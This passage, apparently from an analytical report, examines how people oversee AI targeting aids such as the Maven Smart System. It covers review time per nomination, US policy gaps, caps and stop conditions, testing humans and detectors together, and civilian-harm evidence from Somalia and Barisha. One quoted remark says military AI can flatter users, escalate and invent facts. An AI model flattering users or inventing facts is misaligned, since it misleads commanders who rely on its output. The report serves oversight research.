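If the sources are right, these checks were too limited to be useful. Confirming that a target is male can reveal that a woman was marked by mistake, but it can't distinguish a militant from a male relative or a man with the same name. At 20 seconds per name, one person could review 37,000 names in about 206 hours. At 30 minutes per name, the 20 reviewers in the earlier example would need 116 eight-hour days.

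Outsiders can't settle the dispute, because the officers are anonymous and the military has not released its review logs. Even if officers were required to examine each target, they may not have done so. Human Rights Watch reports in *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) that it has documented four Israeli digital tools in Gaza that rely on faulty data and inexact approximations. This is relevant to the quality of the nominations but doesn't confirm the 20-second figure.

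### The case for speed

Commanders argue that machines gather the information and people still make the decisions. Admiral Brad Cooper, who leads US Central Command, said in March that AI tools sift vast amounts of data in seconds so that leaders can decide "faster than the enemy can react". Klare reports that US officials see this speed as a way to disable Iranian forces before they can recover. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that the department's AI does not select or strike targets autonomously and that commanders remain in charge of every decision, according to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*.

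A slow check can also get people killed. If a launcher near the river can fire and drive away within ten minutes, a 30-minute check lets it escape, and its missiles may hit the brigade. A slow process also leaves commanders acting on older information.

Software that gathers material faster can let reviewers check more nominations without checking them less carefully. Suppose reviewers spend 20 minutes of a 30-minute check finding and opening material, and software cuts those 20 minutes to one. An equally careful check would then take 11 minutes, and the 20 reviewers could do about 870 a day instead of 320. They could nearly keep up with 1,000 nominations a day, but not with 5,000.

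### The case that approval is not control

Critics reply that a person who lacks the time or the information to disagree has a formal role but no real control. The Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, a body of the US House of Representatives, held a hearing on this in September 2026. Oliverio (2026) reports the testimony in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*. "The approval button alone does not demonstrate the control," said Anna Mysyshyn, a Ukrainian researcher on AI governance. She doubted that someone supervising several AI systems could recognise a wrong recommendation and step in before it did harm. She also said AI had cut the time taken for some decisions in Ukraine from hours to minutes.

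Amanda Klasing of Amnesty International USA added that a compressed process makes it hard to tell whether anyone exercised judgement before a strike. A log of approvals won't show whether someone did, because it looks the same in both cases.

Joseph Chapa, a former officer who studies military ethics, thought the debate focused too much on how autonomous a system is. He wanted policymakers to ask whether a system relies on statistical inference, what happens when it fails in a particular setting and whether anyone can audit its decisions afterwards. He warned that small changes in the input to such systems can produce very different outputs. He also called for special training for people who work on targeting.

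Human Rights Watch takes the argument furthest and wants a moratorium on using any AI system as the basis for targeting decisions. It argues that the law requires an attacker to make judgements about a real place and the people in it, but an officer who sees only the software's output is judging a representation he cannot test.

The Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission's *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* lists five witnesses, who came from advocacy groups, research institutes and a university. None was a Pentagon official or serving commander, so nobody at the hearing could say how long reviewers actually get to check.

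Both sides could accept that software saves time, but they differ over how that time is used. Human control improves if a unit uses it to examine the same number of targets more closely. If the unit processes more targets instead, each one gets no more attention than before and perhaps less. In *Written Statement for the Record*, the Pentagon's chief AI officer, Stanley (2026), gave Congress little reason to assume that the time goes to closer examination. He reported more than 13,000 targets struck, a fourfold rise in users and targeting timelines cut "from days into seconds", but gave no figure for reviewers, refusals or minutes per check. The critics are therefore right that approvals alone prove nothing, although the public record doesn't show that US reviewers lacked time across the whole campaign.

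### What Directive 3000.09 covers

The main US policy on human judgement in this area is Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and last revised in January 2023. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) summarises it. Designers must build autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive also requires realistic testing, training, and controls that trained operators can readily understand. Senior officials must approve certain weapons before development and again before fielding, though the deputy secretary can waive this in cases of urgent military need.

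The policy does not ban weapons that select and engage targets on their own or require a person to approve each shot. A US government paper from 2018 calls "appropriate" a flexible term whose meaning differs between weapons and situations. The Cove, an Australian Army website, quotes similarly inexact standards from Britain ("appropriate human oversight") and NATO ("appropriate levels of judgment and care"). A supervisor can't work out from any of these phrases how many minutes a reviewer should have.

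Software that only recommends targets appears to fall outside the directive, which excludes systems that are not weapon systems. If a crew fires a guided missile at a building on MSS's list, the directive classes the missile as semi-autonomous because a human operator selected the target. It regulates the missile, but its rules don't depend on whether the operator selected the target in 30 minutes or with one click.

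Congress is considering whether to close this gap. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning* reports that a House committee's defence bill would extend the policy to AI that supports planning, target development, the choice of weapons or recommendations to engage. Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute called this a "big change", which also suggests that the current policy doesn't cover these tools. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* would go further and treat the software that fuses data and selects targets as a weapon system.

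A Senate committee has adopted an amendment by Senator Mark Kelly that would write the directive into law and require "ultimate human responsibility" for the use of force (Small Wars Journal, *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’*, 2026). A president would find it harder to weaken the current text once it was law, but its exclusions would presumably become law too. As of October, Congress had not settled the final defence bill.

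The directive may soon change. In a memorandum on 5 June 2026, President Trump gave the Pentagon 90 days, until 3 September, to update it. He also called for removing "unnecessary barriers" to rapid deployment of AI while "maintaining rigorous oversight". The Pentagon doesn't appear to have published a new version, and two weeks after the deadline Oliverio was still describing the 2023 text as the current requirement.

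Other Pentagon documents encourage speed. The AI strategy of January 2026 calls for an "AI-first" force and for redesigning military work around what AI can now do. A Bloomberg report carried by NDTV describes a revised targeting doctrine that the military approved in April. The doctrine foresees systems in which AI initiates actions while people monitor them. It also warns against over-reliance on AI output without human oversight and holds commanders responsible for following the law whatever tool they use.

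### The duty to verify

That legal responsibility applies to decision aids regardless of what the directive excludes. Article 57 of the First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires those who plan or decide on an attack to do everything feasible to verify the target. It also requires an attacker to cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not a military one. The United States has not ratified the protocol but accepts a duty to take feasible precautions.

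The law does not set a fixed time for verification because what is feasible depends on the circumstances at the time. A platoon under fire may have only seconds. Human Rights Watch argues that an attacker who chooses a method that shortens the time for verification can't then use lack of time as an excuse. This is an advocacy group's interpretation, and a commander could reply that the enemy often determines how much time there is.

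It helps to ask whether the enemy or the reviewer's own side set the deadline. If a launcher is about to fire, the enemy has set it, and a short check may be all that is feasible. A suspected command post that has stood in the same place for ten years will usually still be there tomorrow. If a reviewer had only two minutes to check that building because the daily plan listed 1,000 others, her own side set the deadline.

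### Caps, tiers and stop conditions

A supervisor can start by capping the number of nominations per day. The cap is 80% of the reviewers' total daily minutes, which leaves room for rushes, divided by the minutes a sound check takes. For the 20 reviewers, that is 9,600 × 0.8 ÷ 30, or 256 nominations. Any nominations above the cap go back to the staff who proposed them, and those staff then have to decide which matter most.

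Commanders will dislike the cap because it will leave some real launchers on the list. A commander who wants more can add reviewers, each of whom raises the limit by about 13 a day. A commander could also override the cap, but should have to sign for the override and record how much checking time each target lost.

Reviewing in tiers makes better use of the same minutes, because some mistakes are much worse than others. The following mix also fits within 80% of the 9,600 minutes.

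| What the software proposes | Check | Minutes each | Number a day | Total minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moving a camera | Spot check afterwards | 1 | 60 | 60 |
| Striking military equipment in the open | One reviewer, live image | 10 | 300 | 3,000 |
| Striking a building | Recent image and an independent source | 30 | 100 | 3,000 |
| Striking a building near civilians, or where sources conflict | Two reviewers with different evidence | 90 | 18 | 1,620 |

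With these tiers, the team can check 418 strike nominations a day instead of 256. The review times are illustrative, and a team would have to measure its own. It also has to avoid moving nominations into the quick tier just because the day is busy. The tier should depend on something a reviewer can see in a fresh image, such as whether the target is a building. If it depended on the database label, a school wrongly listed as a barracks could qualify for the shorter check.

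Stop conditions define in advance when checking has failed, so that a tired reviewer doesn't have to argue that it has. A single nomination should stop if the target's label has expired, if two sources disagree about what the target is, or if the reviewer can't open the original evidence. The reviewer should also be able to stop it herself, with no more typing than an approval takes.

Other conditions should halt the whole flow. These could include a confirmed strike on the wrong target, a new version of the detection model that nobody has tested locally, or a median check time below half the planned figure. A long run without a refusal is another warning. If reviewers normally refuse 5% of nominations, the chance of 100 approvals in a row is about 0.6%. Such a run may mean that the software has improved or that reviewers have stopped checking carefully, and the supervisor should find out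 which before they review the next hundred nominations.

The shift supervisor should be able to halt the flow without asking permission, because those she would have to ask may be under pressure to keep up the pace. A more senior officer should restart it only after recording what went wrong and what has changed. Approvals from the hours before the halt also need a second look if the strikes haven't yet taken place, starting with the buildings.

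## Testing the human and the machine together

Limiting the number of nominations gives reviewers time to check each one, but it doesn't show how many mistakes they catch. A supervisor needs to know how accurate her analysts are when they use a detector, but suppliers usually report how accurate the detector is by itself. The analysts' accuracy with the detector can fall when the detector improves.

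### How a better detector can make a worse team

Suppose the detector is right in a share r of cases. Analysts accept a share a of its right outputs (correct acceptance) and reject a share b of its wrong ones (correct rejection). If rejecting a wrong output always leads them to the right answer, then

team accuracy = r × a + (1 − r) × b

The supplier's test measures only r. The table uses invented figures for two versions of one detector.

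| Out of 1,000 cases | Version 1 | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Detector right | 920 | 950 |
| Share of right outputs that analysts accept | 98% | 98% |
| Share of wrong outputs that analysts reject | 75% | 20% |
| Right outputs rejected | 18 | 19 |
| Wrong outputs accepted | 20 | 40 |
| Team errors | 38 | 59 |

Version 2 makes 30 fewer mistakes than version 1, but the team makes 21 more with it. Correct rejection could fall like this because analysts check a more reliable detector less, or because the remaining mistakes are also hard for people to see.

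She can't use a and b from another unit's test either, because both depend on the display, the workload and how long the analysts have been on watch.

### Three conditions on the same cases

A sound test compares the analyst alone, the detector alone and the two together. Military Times repeated old Maven figures of about 60% for the software and 84% for analysts, but these don't show how well analysts did when they could see the software's detection boxes, which is how the military uses it.

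All three conditions need the same images, or one may get easier ones. But an analyst who has seen an image will remember it. The usual solution is to split the images into two sets. Half the analysts work through set A with the detector and set B without it, and the other half do the reverse. Every image is then viewed both with and without the detector, and no analyst sees the same image twice.

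The test also needs plenty of cases in which the machine is wrong. If the detector is right 95% of the time, a random 200 images will include only about ten of its mistakes. The tester can add more, but then has to correct the overall result for the higher error rate. Suppose the detector is wrong in 50 of 250 test cases, and analysts accept 96% of its right outputs and reject 80% of its wrong ones. The detector alone scores 80% on this test and the team scores 93%. In the field, with 5% of outputs wrong, the detector alone would score 95% and the team 95.2%. In 1,000 cases, the analysts would correct 40 mistakes and introduce 38, so a buyer who saw only the test score would greatly overestimate how much they add. Their review may still be worthwhile if the 40 corrected mistakes include a school listed as a barracks.

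Adding mistakes also changes behaviour, because analysts who meet a wrong output every few minutes will check more carefully than in an ordinary week. A team therefore needs a concentrated test to measure correct rejection precisely, and a few errors hidden in normal shifts to check whether the result holds when nobody expects a test. Both should include the usual chat messages and second feed.

### What such comparisons have found

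*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone, 2024) is a meta-analysis of 370 comparisons from 106 experiments that reported results for people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, people with AI did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations, but worse than whichever of the two was better alone by 0.23 standard deviations (95% interval 0.07 to 0.39).

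When people outperformed the AI, the combination beat both, by 0.46 over people alone, but adding a person reduced performance by 0.54 when the AI was better. This may be because someone who is better than the software at a task can also tell when it is wrong.

The losses came in tasks where people decided between options, which includes most target review. Tasks in which people created something, such as text, showed a gain of 0.19, but there were few such comparisons and the gain wasn't statistically significant. Showing explanations or confidence scores made no significant difference.

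If this pattern holds in ISR, the version of Maven that was less accurate than the analysts should have helped them, while a detector that outperforms analysts may do worse with them than without them. It may not hold, because results varied widely between experiments, which dated from 2020 to mid-2023 and mostly had little in common with an ISR operations floor. Lower average accuracy also isn't enough reason to remove the reviewer, because the average counts a mislabelled truck and a mislabelled school equally, and a commander needs the reviewer mainly to catch the mislabelled school. Still, the finding undermines the assumption that adding a person to a machine makes it safer.

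Newer findings are mixed. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (2026), Bean and colleagues gave about 1,300 people in Britain descriptions of medical problems. Language models working alone named a relevant condition in about 95% of cases. People who consulted the same models did so in less than 35%, no better than people who used their usual sources. Some information was lost in the conversations between people and models, which tests of the model alone leave out. The models were from 2024, and the participants had no medical training.

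In 2025, Hernström and colleagues reported a Swedish breast-screening trial of more than 100,000 women. It is closer to an image analyst's work because the readers were professionals and the targets were rare. Software sorted the X-rays by risk, so that one radiologist read most of them and two read the riskiest, with suspicious areas marked. Radiologists using the software found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, against 5.0 for two radiologists without it, and reading work fell by 44%. The trial had no machine-only condition, so it doesn't show how much the radiologists added. Still, it shows that people and software together can search successfully for rare targets, at least where hospitals can follow up patients and learn what the readers missed, whereas ISR teams rarely learn what they missed.

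### What to measure

A single accuracy score hides most of what a supervisor needs, so a test should report several measures separately.

| Measure | How to calculate it | What it can hide |
|---|---|---|
| Correct acceptance | Right outputs accepted ÷ all right outputs | Analysts who accept everything score 100% |
| Correct rejection | Wrong outputs rejected ÷ all wrong outputs | Analysts who reject everything score 100% |
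| Detection of uncued objects | Unboxed objects found with the detector on, compared with the same objects when it is off | Objects the detector wasn't trained to find, if the test leaves them out |
| Time to notice a failure | Minutes from the start of a fault until someone reports it | People who never notice |
| Situation awareness | Share of questions answered correctly when the task stops | Guessing, and questions that are too easy |

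The two advice measures are best read together, and d′ can combine them into one measure of how well analysts tell good outputs from bad. For uncued objects, the difference between analysts' detection rates with the detector on and off matters more than either rate alone. If analysts find 70% of certain vehicles with the detector off and 50% when it is drawing boxes around other objects nearby, the boxes have lowered the detection rate by 20 percentage points.

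Time to notice a failure is easy to miscalculate, because an average can leave out the analysts who never noticed. Suppose a detector stops marking launchers ten minutes into a watch. Six of ten analysts report the fault, after 2, 3, 4, 6, 9 and 12 minutes. The other four never do, and would have worked with a broken detector until the end of the shift. The average for the six who noticed is six minutes, but the median for all ten is 10.5 minutes.

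To measure situation awareness, a tester can freeze the task without warning, hide the screen and ask the operator what is going on. Endsley developed this method, the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique, in the 1980s. Bowers, Agbeyibor and colleagues (2025), in *Model Cards for AI Teammates*, used it in a simulated ISR game. They stopped the game every minute and asked participants for the location and remaining health of their own aircraft and the software's. Each person answered 48 questions over 12 stops.

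Those questions mainly test perception. For the analyst at the river, a tester could ask which vehicles have moved since the last pass (perception), whether the battery is preparing to leave (comprehension) and where the launcher will be in ten minutes (projection). Some questions should concern objects the machine has not marked with a box. With frequent stops, people soon learn what the tester will ask and start memorising it.

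### Forty errors caught out of fifty

A seeded error is a known mistake that the tester hides among the outputs, such as a box on a tanker, a launcher without a box or an expired label. The purpose here is measurement, though inserted targets can also help keep analysts alert.

Suppose a crew catches 40 of 50 seeded errors, or 80%. Another 50 errors would probably give a somewhat different result, so the tester needs the range of true catch rates that fit the data. The Wilson formula for a 95% interval is

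(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) ÷ (1 + z²/n)

With p = 0.8, n = 50 and z = 1.96, the interval is about 67% to 89%, so the crew may be missing anywhere from one error in nine to one in three. If the commander requires a catch rate of at least 75%, this test can't show whether the crew meets it. The next table shows how slowly the interval narrows in larger tests when crews catch 80% of errors.

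| Seeded errors | Caught | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 8 | 49% to 94% |
| 50 | 40 | 67% to 89% |
| 100 | 80 | 71% to 87% |
| 200 | 160 | 74% to 85% |
| 300 | 240 | 75% to 84% |

Raising the lower end to 75% takes about 290 errors. If one case in 20 contains a seeded error, 300 errors require 6,000 cases, or 33 hours at 20 seconds per case. Seeding one case in five cuts this to a little over eight hours but makes the test less like real work.

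Ten analysts could share the 300 errors, but the test would then measure each analyst's catch rate much less precisely than the crew's. For an analyst who catches 24 of her 30 errors, the interval for her catch rate runs from 63% to 90%. The formula also assumes every error is an independent trial. If two tired analysts account for most of the misses, the formula understates the uncertainty about how another crew would do.

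The types of error the crew catches matter as much as the number. A crew that caught 40 of 50 errors could have caught all 30 wrong boxes but only 10 of 20 missing ones. The interval for its catch rate on missing boxes would then be 30% to 70%, and the crew would need training or a different search routine for them. Small tests are useful for finding weaknesses like this, but they can't support certifying the crew as safe.

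### Training with the machine's failures

In Bahner, Hüper and Manzey's 2008 experiment, people who had seen an automated aid make wrong diagnoses in training later checked its advice more thoroughly. All 24 participants had been warned that the aid could be wrong, so the warning alone was less effective than experiencing its errors. When the aid eventually gave a false diagnosis, the people who followed it tended to be those who had checked least. So few people followed it that the experiment is better evidence about how much people check than about whether checking prevents errors.

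Bowers and colleagues compared ways of introducing people to a software teammate in the ISR game. Sixty university students and staff, most of them regular video-game players, each flew one aircraft while software flew another. Each team had four minutes per round to identify targets and the weapons around them. Getting close enough to identify a weapon could damage the aircraft, but the software's aircraft was tougher. Twenty people read a six-page description of how the software made decisions, twenty flew a practice round with it, and twenty learned only how to give it commands.

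In the early rounds, people who had read about the software or practised with it were more likely to send it to identify weapons, which made use of its tougher aircraft. The others learned to do this on their own, and by the last two rounds the groups played similarly. Average scores were almost the same (1,287 for those who read about it, 1,295 for those who practised and 1,275 for the rest), although the groups were too small to rule out a difference of about a hundred points.

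The two methods had different weaknesses. Readers understood the software's rules best but often needed a round or two to apply them. They also tended to leave all the risk to the software, which produced steady scores of around 1,300 but few higher ones. People who practised experimented more but reported more effort and frustration. Bowers and colleagues recommend combining the two methods, which seems sensible, though they didn't test the combination. Seven of the 60 participants sent the software so many orders that they neglected their own aircraft.

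Prior knowledge of AI didn't clearly help. Among those who had read or practised, people with AI experience averaged 1.45 out of 3 on questions about what the software would do, against 2.11 for people without it. They may have expected it to work like systems they already knew. This fits poorly with Horowitz and Kahn's survey, in which people with the most AI background chose best between their own answers and the machine's. The game was much smaller, and its questions covered only one piece of software. Perhaps general knowledge helps people judge advice but doesn't replace an introduction to the system they will use.

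An earlier Georgia Tech study by some of the same researchers tested ways of sharing control rather than ways of training. *Joint Intelligence, Surveillance, and Reconnaissance Mission Collaboration with Autonomous Pilots*, by Agbeyibor, Ruia and colleagues, describes an experiment in which 27 people searched for hostile ships among fishing and cargo vessels off San Diego, in a simulated aircraft flown by a software pilot. Each person worked with four kinds of pilot at two levels of workload. Participants clearly preferred the pilot that followed their route but steered around enemy weapons. They disliked the one that could refuse their waypoints without giving a reason. Participants without AI experience had expected more of the software than the others and were less satisfied with it.

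The researchers say the design limited comparisons between the pilots, and that they need to test more workload levels to isolate effects on the mission. The study is therefore evidence of what people want from a software pilot, which may not be what helps them perform best.

Neither Georgia Tech study tested whether people noticed wrong labels, so Bahner's method seems the better starting point for an image analyst. Replay sessions after a watch could give analysts the same experience, using recent mistakes by the team's own detector. The supervisor should then test them on different mistakes, because catching the same ten again would show only that they remember them.

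### A new version needs a new team test

In *Updates in Human-AI Teams* (2019), Bansal and colleagues showed that an update can make software more accurate but lead its users to make less accurate decisions. Users learn where the software tends to fail, and if the new version fails somewhere else, they trust it where they shouldn't. Bansal and colleagues scored an update's compatibility as the share of cases the old version got right that the new version also gets right.

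The two detector versions from the start of this section could behave this way. Suppose version 2 corrects 70 of version 1's 80 mistakes but makes 40 new ones. Its compatibility is high, at 880 out of 920, or 96%, but 40 of its 50 mistakes are in places where analysts have learned not to look. If analysts still catch three-quarters of the ten old mistakes but only two or three of the 40 new ones, they reject about 20% of wrong outputs, as in the table.

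Moving the same version to a new place can have a similar effect. GZERO Media's *Inside the Pentagon's AI war machine* reports that algorithms trained in one environment fail in another. It also quotes Katrina Manson saying that the US military knows AI can flatter users, escalate and invent facts, but that "they do not yet have sufficient fixes". A language-model assistant may therefore need retesting even after an update meant only to improve its writing.

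Engineers can do much of the work without analysts by running both versions on the same stored images and listing every case where the outputs differ. In the example, they would find 110 differences in 1,000 cases, including the 40 new mistakes. Mixing those 40 with 120 correct outputs makes a test that takes under an hour at 20 seconds a case. The test would reveal a collapse in correct rejection, but not a small change. If a crew catches 45 of 50 errors before an update and 40 of 50 afterwards, the true change could be anywhere from a fall of 24 percentage points to a rise of four.

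### Twenty people against two thousand

The military's best-known evidence for the Maven Smart System (MSS) is a comparison in which about 20 people matched an Iraq War targeting cell of more than 2,000. The comparison comes from the 18th Airborne Corps' Scarlet Dragon exercises. It is at least more relevant than a detector score because it concerns whole teams. CSIS quotes an assessment that the Iraq cell is widely seen as the most efficient in US military history. Airwars' *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (2026) reports that the admiral who then led the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA) went further, saying the small team had exceeded it.

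These accounts cover staffing and output, but not how many wrong targets either cell nominated or how many real ones it missed. The comparison also can't isolate the contribution of MSS, because it is between an exercise and a war, and sensors, communications and maps improved in the 20 years between them. Exercise organisers decide where the targets are, so they could have counted errors fairly easily, and may have done so without publishing the result. A more informative exercise would give the same targets and decoys to two cells of 20, one with MSS and one without.

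Other claims have the same gap. Airwars reports that Maven can make 1,000 targeting decisions an hour, which would leave 20 people 72 seconds for each decision. Palantir's technology chief, Shyam Sankar, said in a clip in Democracy Now!'s *The AI War on Iran* that 50 to 100 people had taken six months to work on about 1,000 targets for the Iraq invasion. In the Iran war, he said, one person did the equivalent work on twice as many targets in two weeks. Even working 12 hours every day, that person would have had five minutes per target. Both figures may include items that needed little thought or that other people had already examined.

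Steven Feldstein, a former US official now at the Carnegie Endowment, makes a related criticism in O'Connor (2026), *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*. He argues that the military uses these systems mainly to generate as many potential targets as possible, and that leaders have confused speed and scale with victory. A team test can show whether the extra targets are real, but not whether a campaign will succeed.

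### Somalia before and after Maven

*Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) is one public attempt to measure outcomes. It uses Airwars' records of alleged US strikes and reported civilian harm in Somalia to compare the two years before the US military introduced Maven there in December 2017 with the two years after. The Intercept published the same analysis as *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*, so the two articles are one source. The figures below come from a summary of that analysis, Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026).

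| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Minimum civilian deaths | 25 | 79 |
| Strikes with reported civilian harm | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |
| Minimum deaths per strike (calculated) | 0.39 | 0.52 |

Most of the rise in deaths came with the rise in strikes. At the earlier rate, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians, so of the 54 additional deaths, 35 correspond to more strikes and 19 to more deaths per strike. The share of strikes that harmed civilians rose from one in seven (about nine strikes) to one in five (about 31), but this change could be due to chance. Because the numbers are small, the 95% interval for the difference runs from a fall of about four percentage points to a rise of about 17.

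Adjusting for the number of strikes could also hide an effect of Maven. Maven's purpose was to find more targets faster. If it led to more strikes, the deaths in the additional strikes are part of its effect, even if each strike was as accurate as before.

The larger problem is that other things changed too. In 2017, the Trump administration declared part of Somalia an area of active hostilities and dropped a requirement of near certainty that a strike would not harm civilians. Oladipo (2026), in *Why US airstrikes in Somalia are reaching record levels under Trump*, adds that the administration moved approval out of the White House and let lower-ranking commanders authorise strikes. Bot Mutiny also mentions greater use of private contractors. Any of these could have increased both strikes and deaths without Maven. The looser rules also preceded Maven, so the "before" period mixes two sets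 of rules. It would be fairer to compare only the 2017 months under the new rules with the period after Maven's arrival, though that would leave even fewer strikes.

The counts are contested. US Africa Command maintained in early 2020 that more than a decade of operations in Somalia had killed only two civilians, according to The Intercept (2020). Its internal documents listed seven reports of attacks by US and allied forces that had allegedly killed or wounded at least 18 civilians in the first half of 2019 alone. The official count would leave almost nothing to compare. Airwars' records also have limits. Its *US Forces in Somalia* explains that the CIA neither confirms nor denies its strikes and that it is increasingly hard to tell who carried out an attack.

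Shabibi concludes that there is no evidence that AI reduced harm or made targeting more accurate. The analysis supports this conclusion but does not show that Maven caused the additional deaths, and The Intercept acknowledges that other factors contributed. Palantir told Airwars and The Intercept that Maven's technology is critical to protecting civilians in war, but the summary includes no figures from the company.

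### The van at Barisha

Shabibi also describes Maven's role in one strike in unusually specific terms. In October 2019, US special forces raided the compound of the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi near the Syrian village of Barisha. While most US sensors were watching the compound, Maven detected a vehicle about 300 metres away that human observers had missed. The ground commander called in an attack, which hit a van with three men in it. This account of Maven's role relies on Manson's 2026 book.

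Airwars' *Civilian Casualties* names the dead as Khaled Mustafa Qurmo, 27, and his cousin Khaled Abdel Majid Qurmo, 30. The survivor, Barakat, lost his right arm. He said they had finished work at an olive press and his friends were driving him home.

The US military rejected his claim, saying the men were enemy combatants who had ignored warning shots, according to NPR. A 14-page internal review concluded that the raid had harmed no civilians. The review considered evidence from NPR and Airwars, an Airwars staff member writes in Just Security's *Baghdadi Raid Documents Suggest New US Standards for Assessing Civilian Harm*. But NPR's *Pentagon Says 2 Men Killed In Baghdadi Raid Were Combatants* (2020) reports that the military found no weapons, and NPR later obtained confidential documents that it says show flaws in the Pentagon's case. The Pentagon opened a second, formal investigation but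 has never released the results.

Barisha would count as a success in a test of the detector, whether Barakat or the military is right, because the software found a vehicle that the analysts had missed. If the military is right, the human and the machine together also worked as intended. But if Barakat is telling the truth, the mistake was in deciding who was inside and whether they were a threat, a decision the military had only a short time to make after the detection.

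### Records for a sound comparison

Investigators often can't tell which strikes involved AI. In February 2024, US aircraft struck more than 85 targets in Iraq and Syria, and Central Command's technology chief said computer vision had helped find them. One of the strikes killed Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student, and the military later accepted that it had killed a civilian unintentionally. When Airwars and The Independent asked about the role of AI, a spokesperson first said there was "no indication" of its use, then that the military had "no way of knowing" whether this was one of the strikes the technology chief had described. Airwars has reviewed hundreds of US assessments of civilian harm and says none examined the technology used to choose the target.

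Some of the necessary records may already exist in separate places. Airwars reports, for example, that the NGA puts a standard notice on AI-generated intelligence products. Including that notice in the strike file would answer the most basic question, which is whether the strike drew on AI-generated intelligence. A proper comparison would need records for every nomination, including those that reviewers refused.

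| Record | What it would make possible |
|---|---|
| Whether AI was used, which version and what it proposed | Separating assisted strikes from the rest |
| What the reviewer saw, changed and refused, and how long she took | Measuring correct acceptance and rejection |
| The rules in force and the rank of the approving officer | Separating the effect of software from that of policy |
| What the target turned out to be, from evidence gathered afterwards | Counting errors, not just strikes |
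| Targets found later that neither person nor machine had flagged | Estimating misses |

Even with complete records, comparing strikes made with and without AI could mislead, because commanders may use AI for the hardest cases, or the easiest. Introducing a new version to some units a few months before others would help, especially if the order were random, because a change in the rules would affect both groups. To reliably detect a rise from 14% to 20% in the share of strikes that harm civilians, an investigator would need records of about 600 strikes with the software and 600 without it. The Somalia analysis covered 217 strikes in total. The Iran campaign had more than 13,000, which would be ample if the files recorded how the military chose each target and what it hit.
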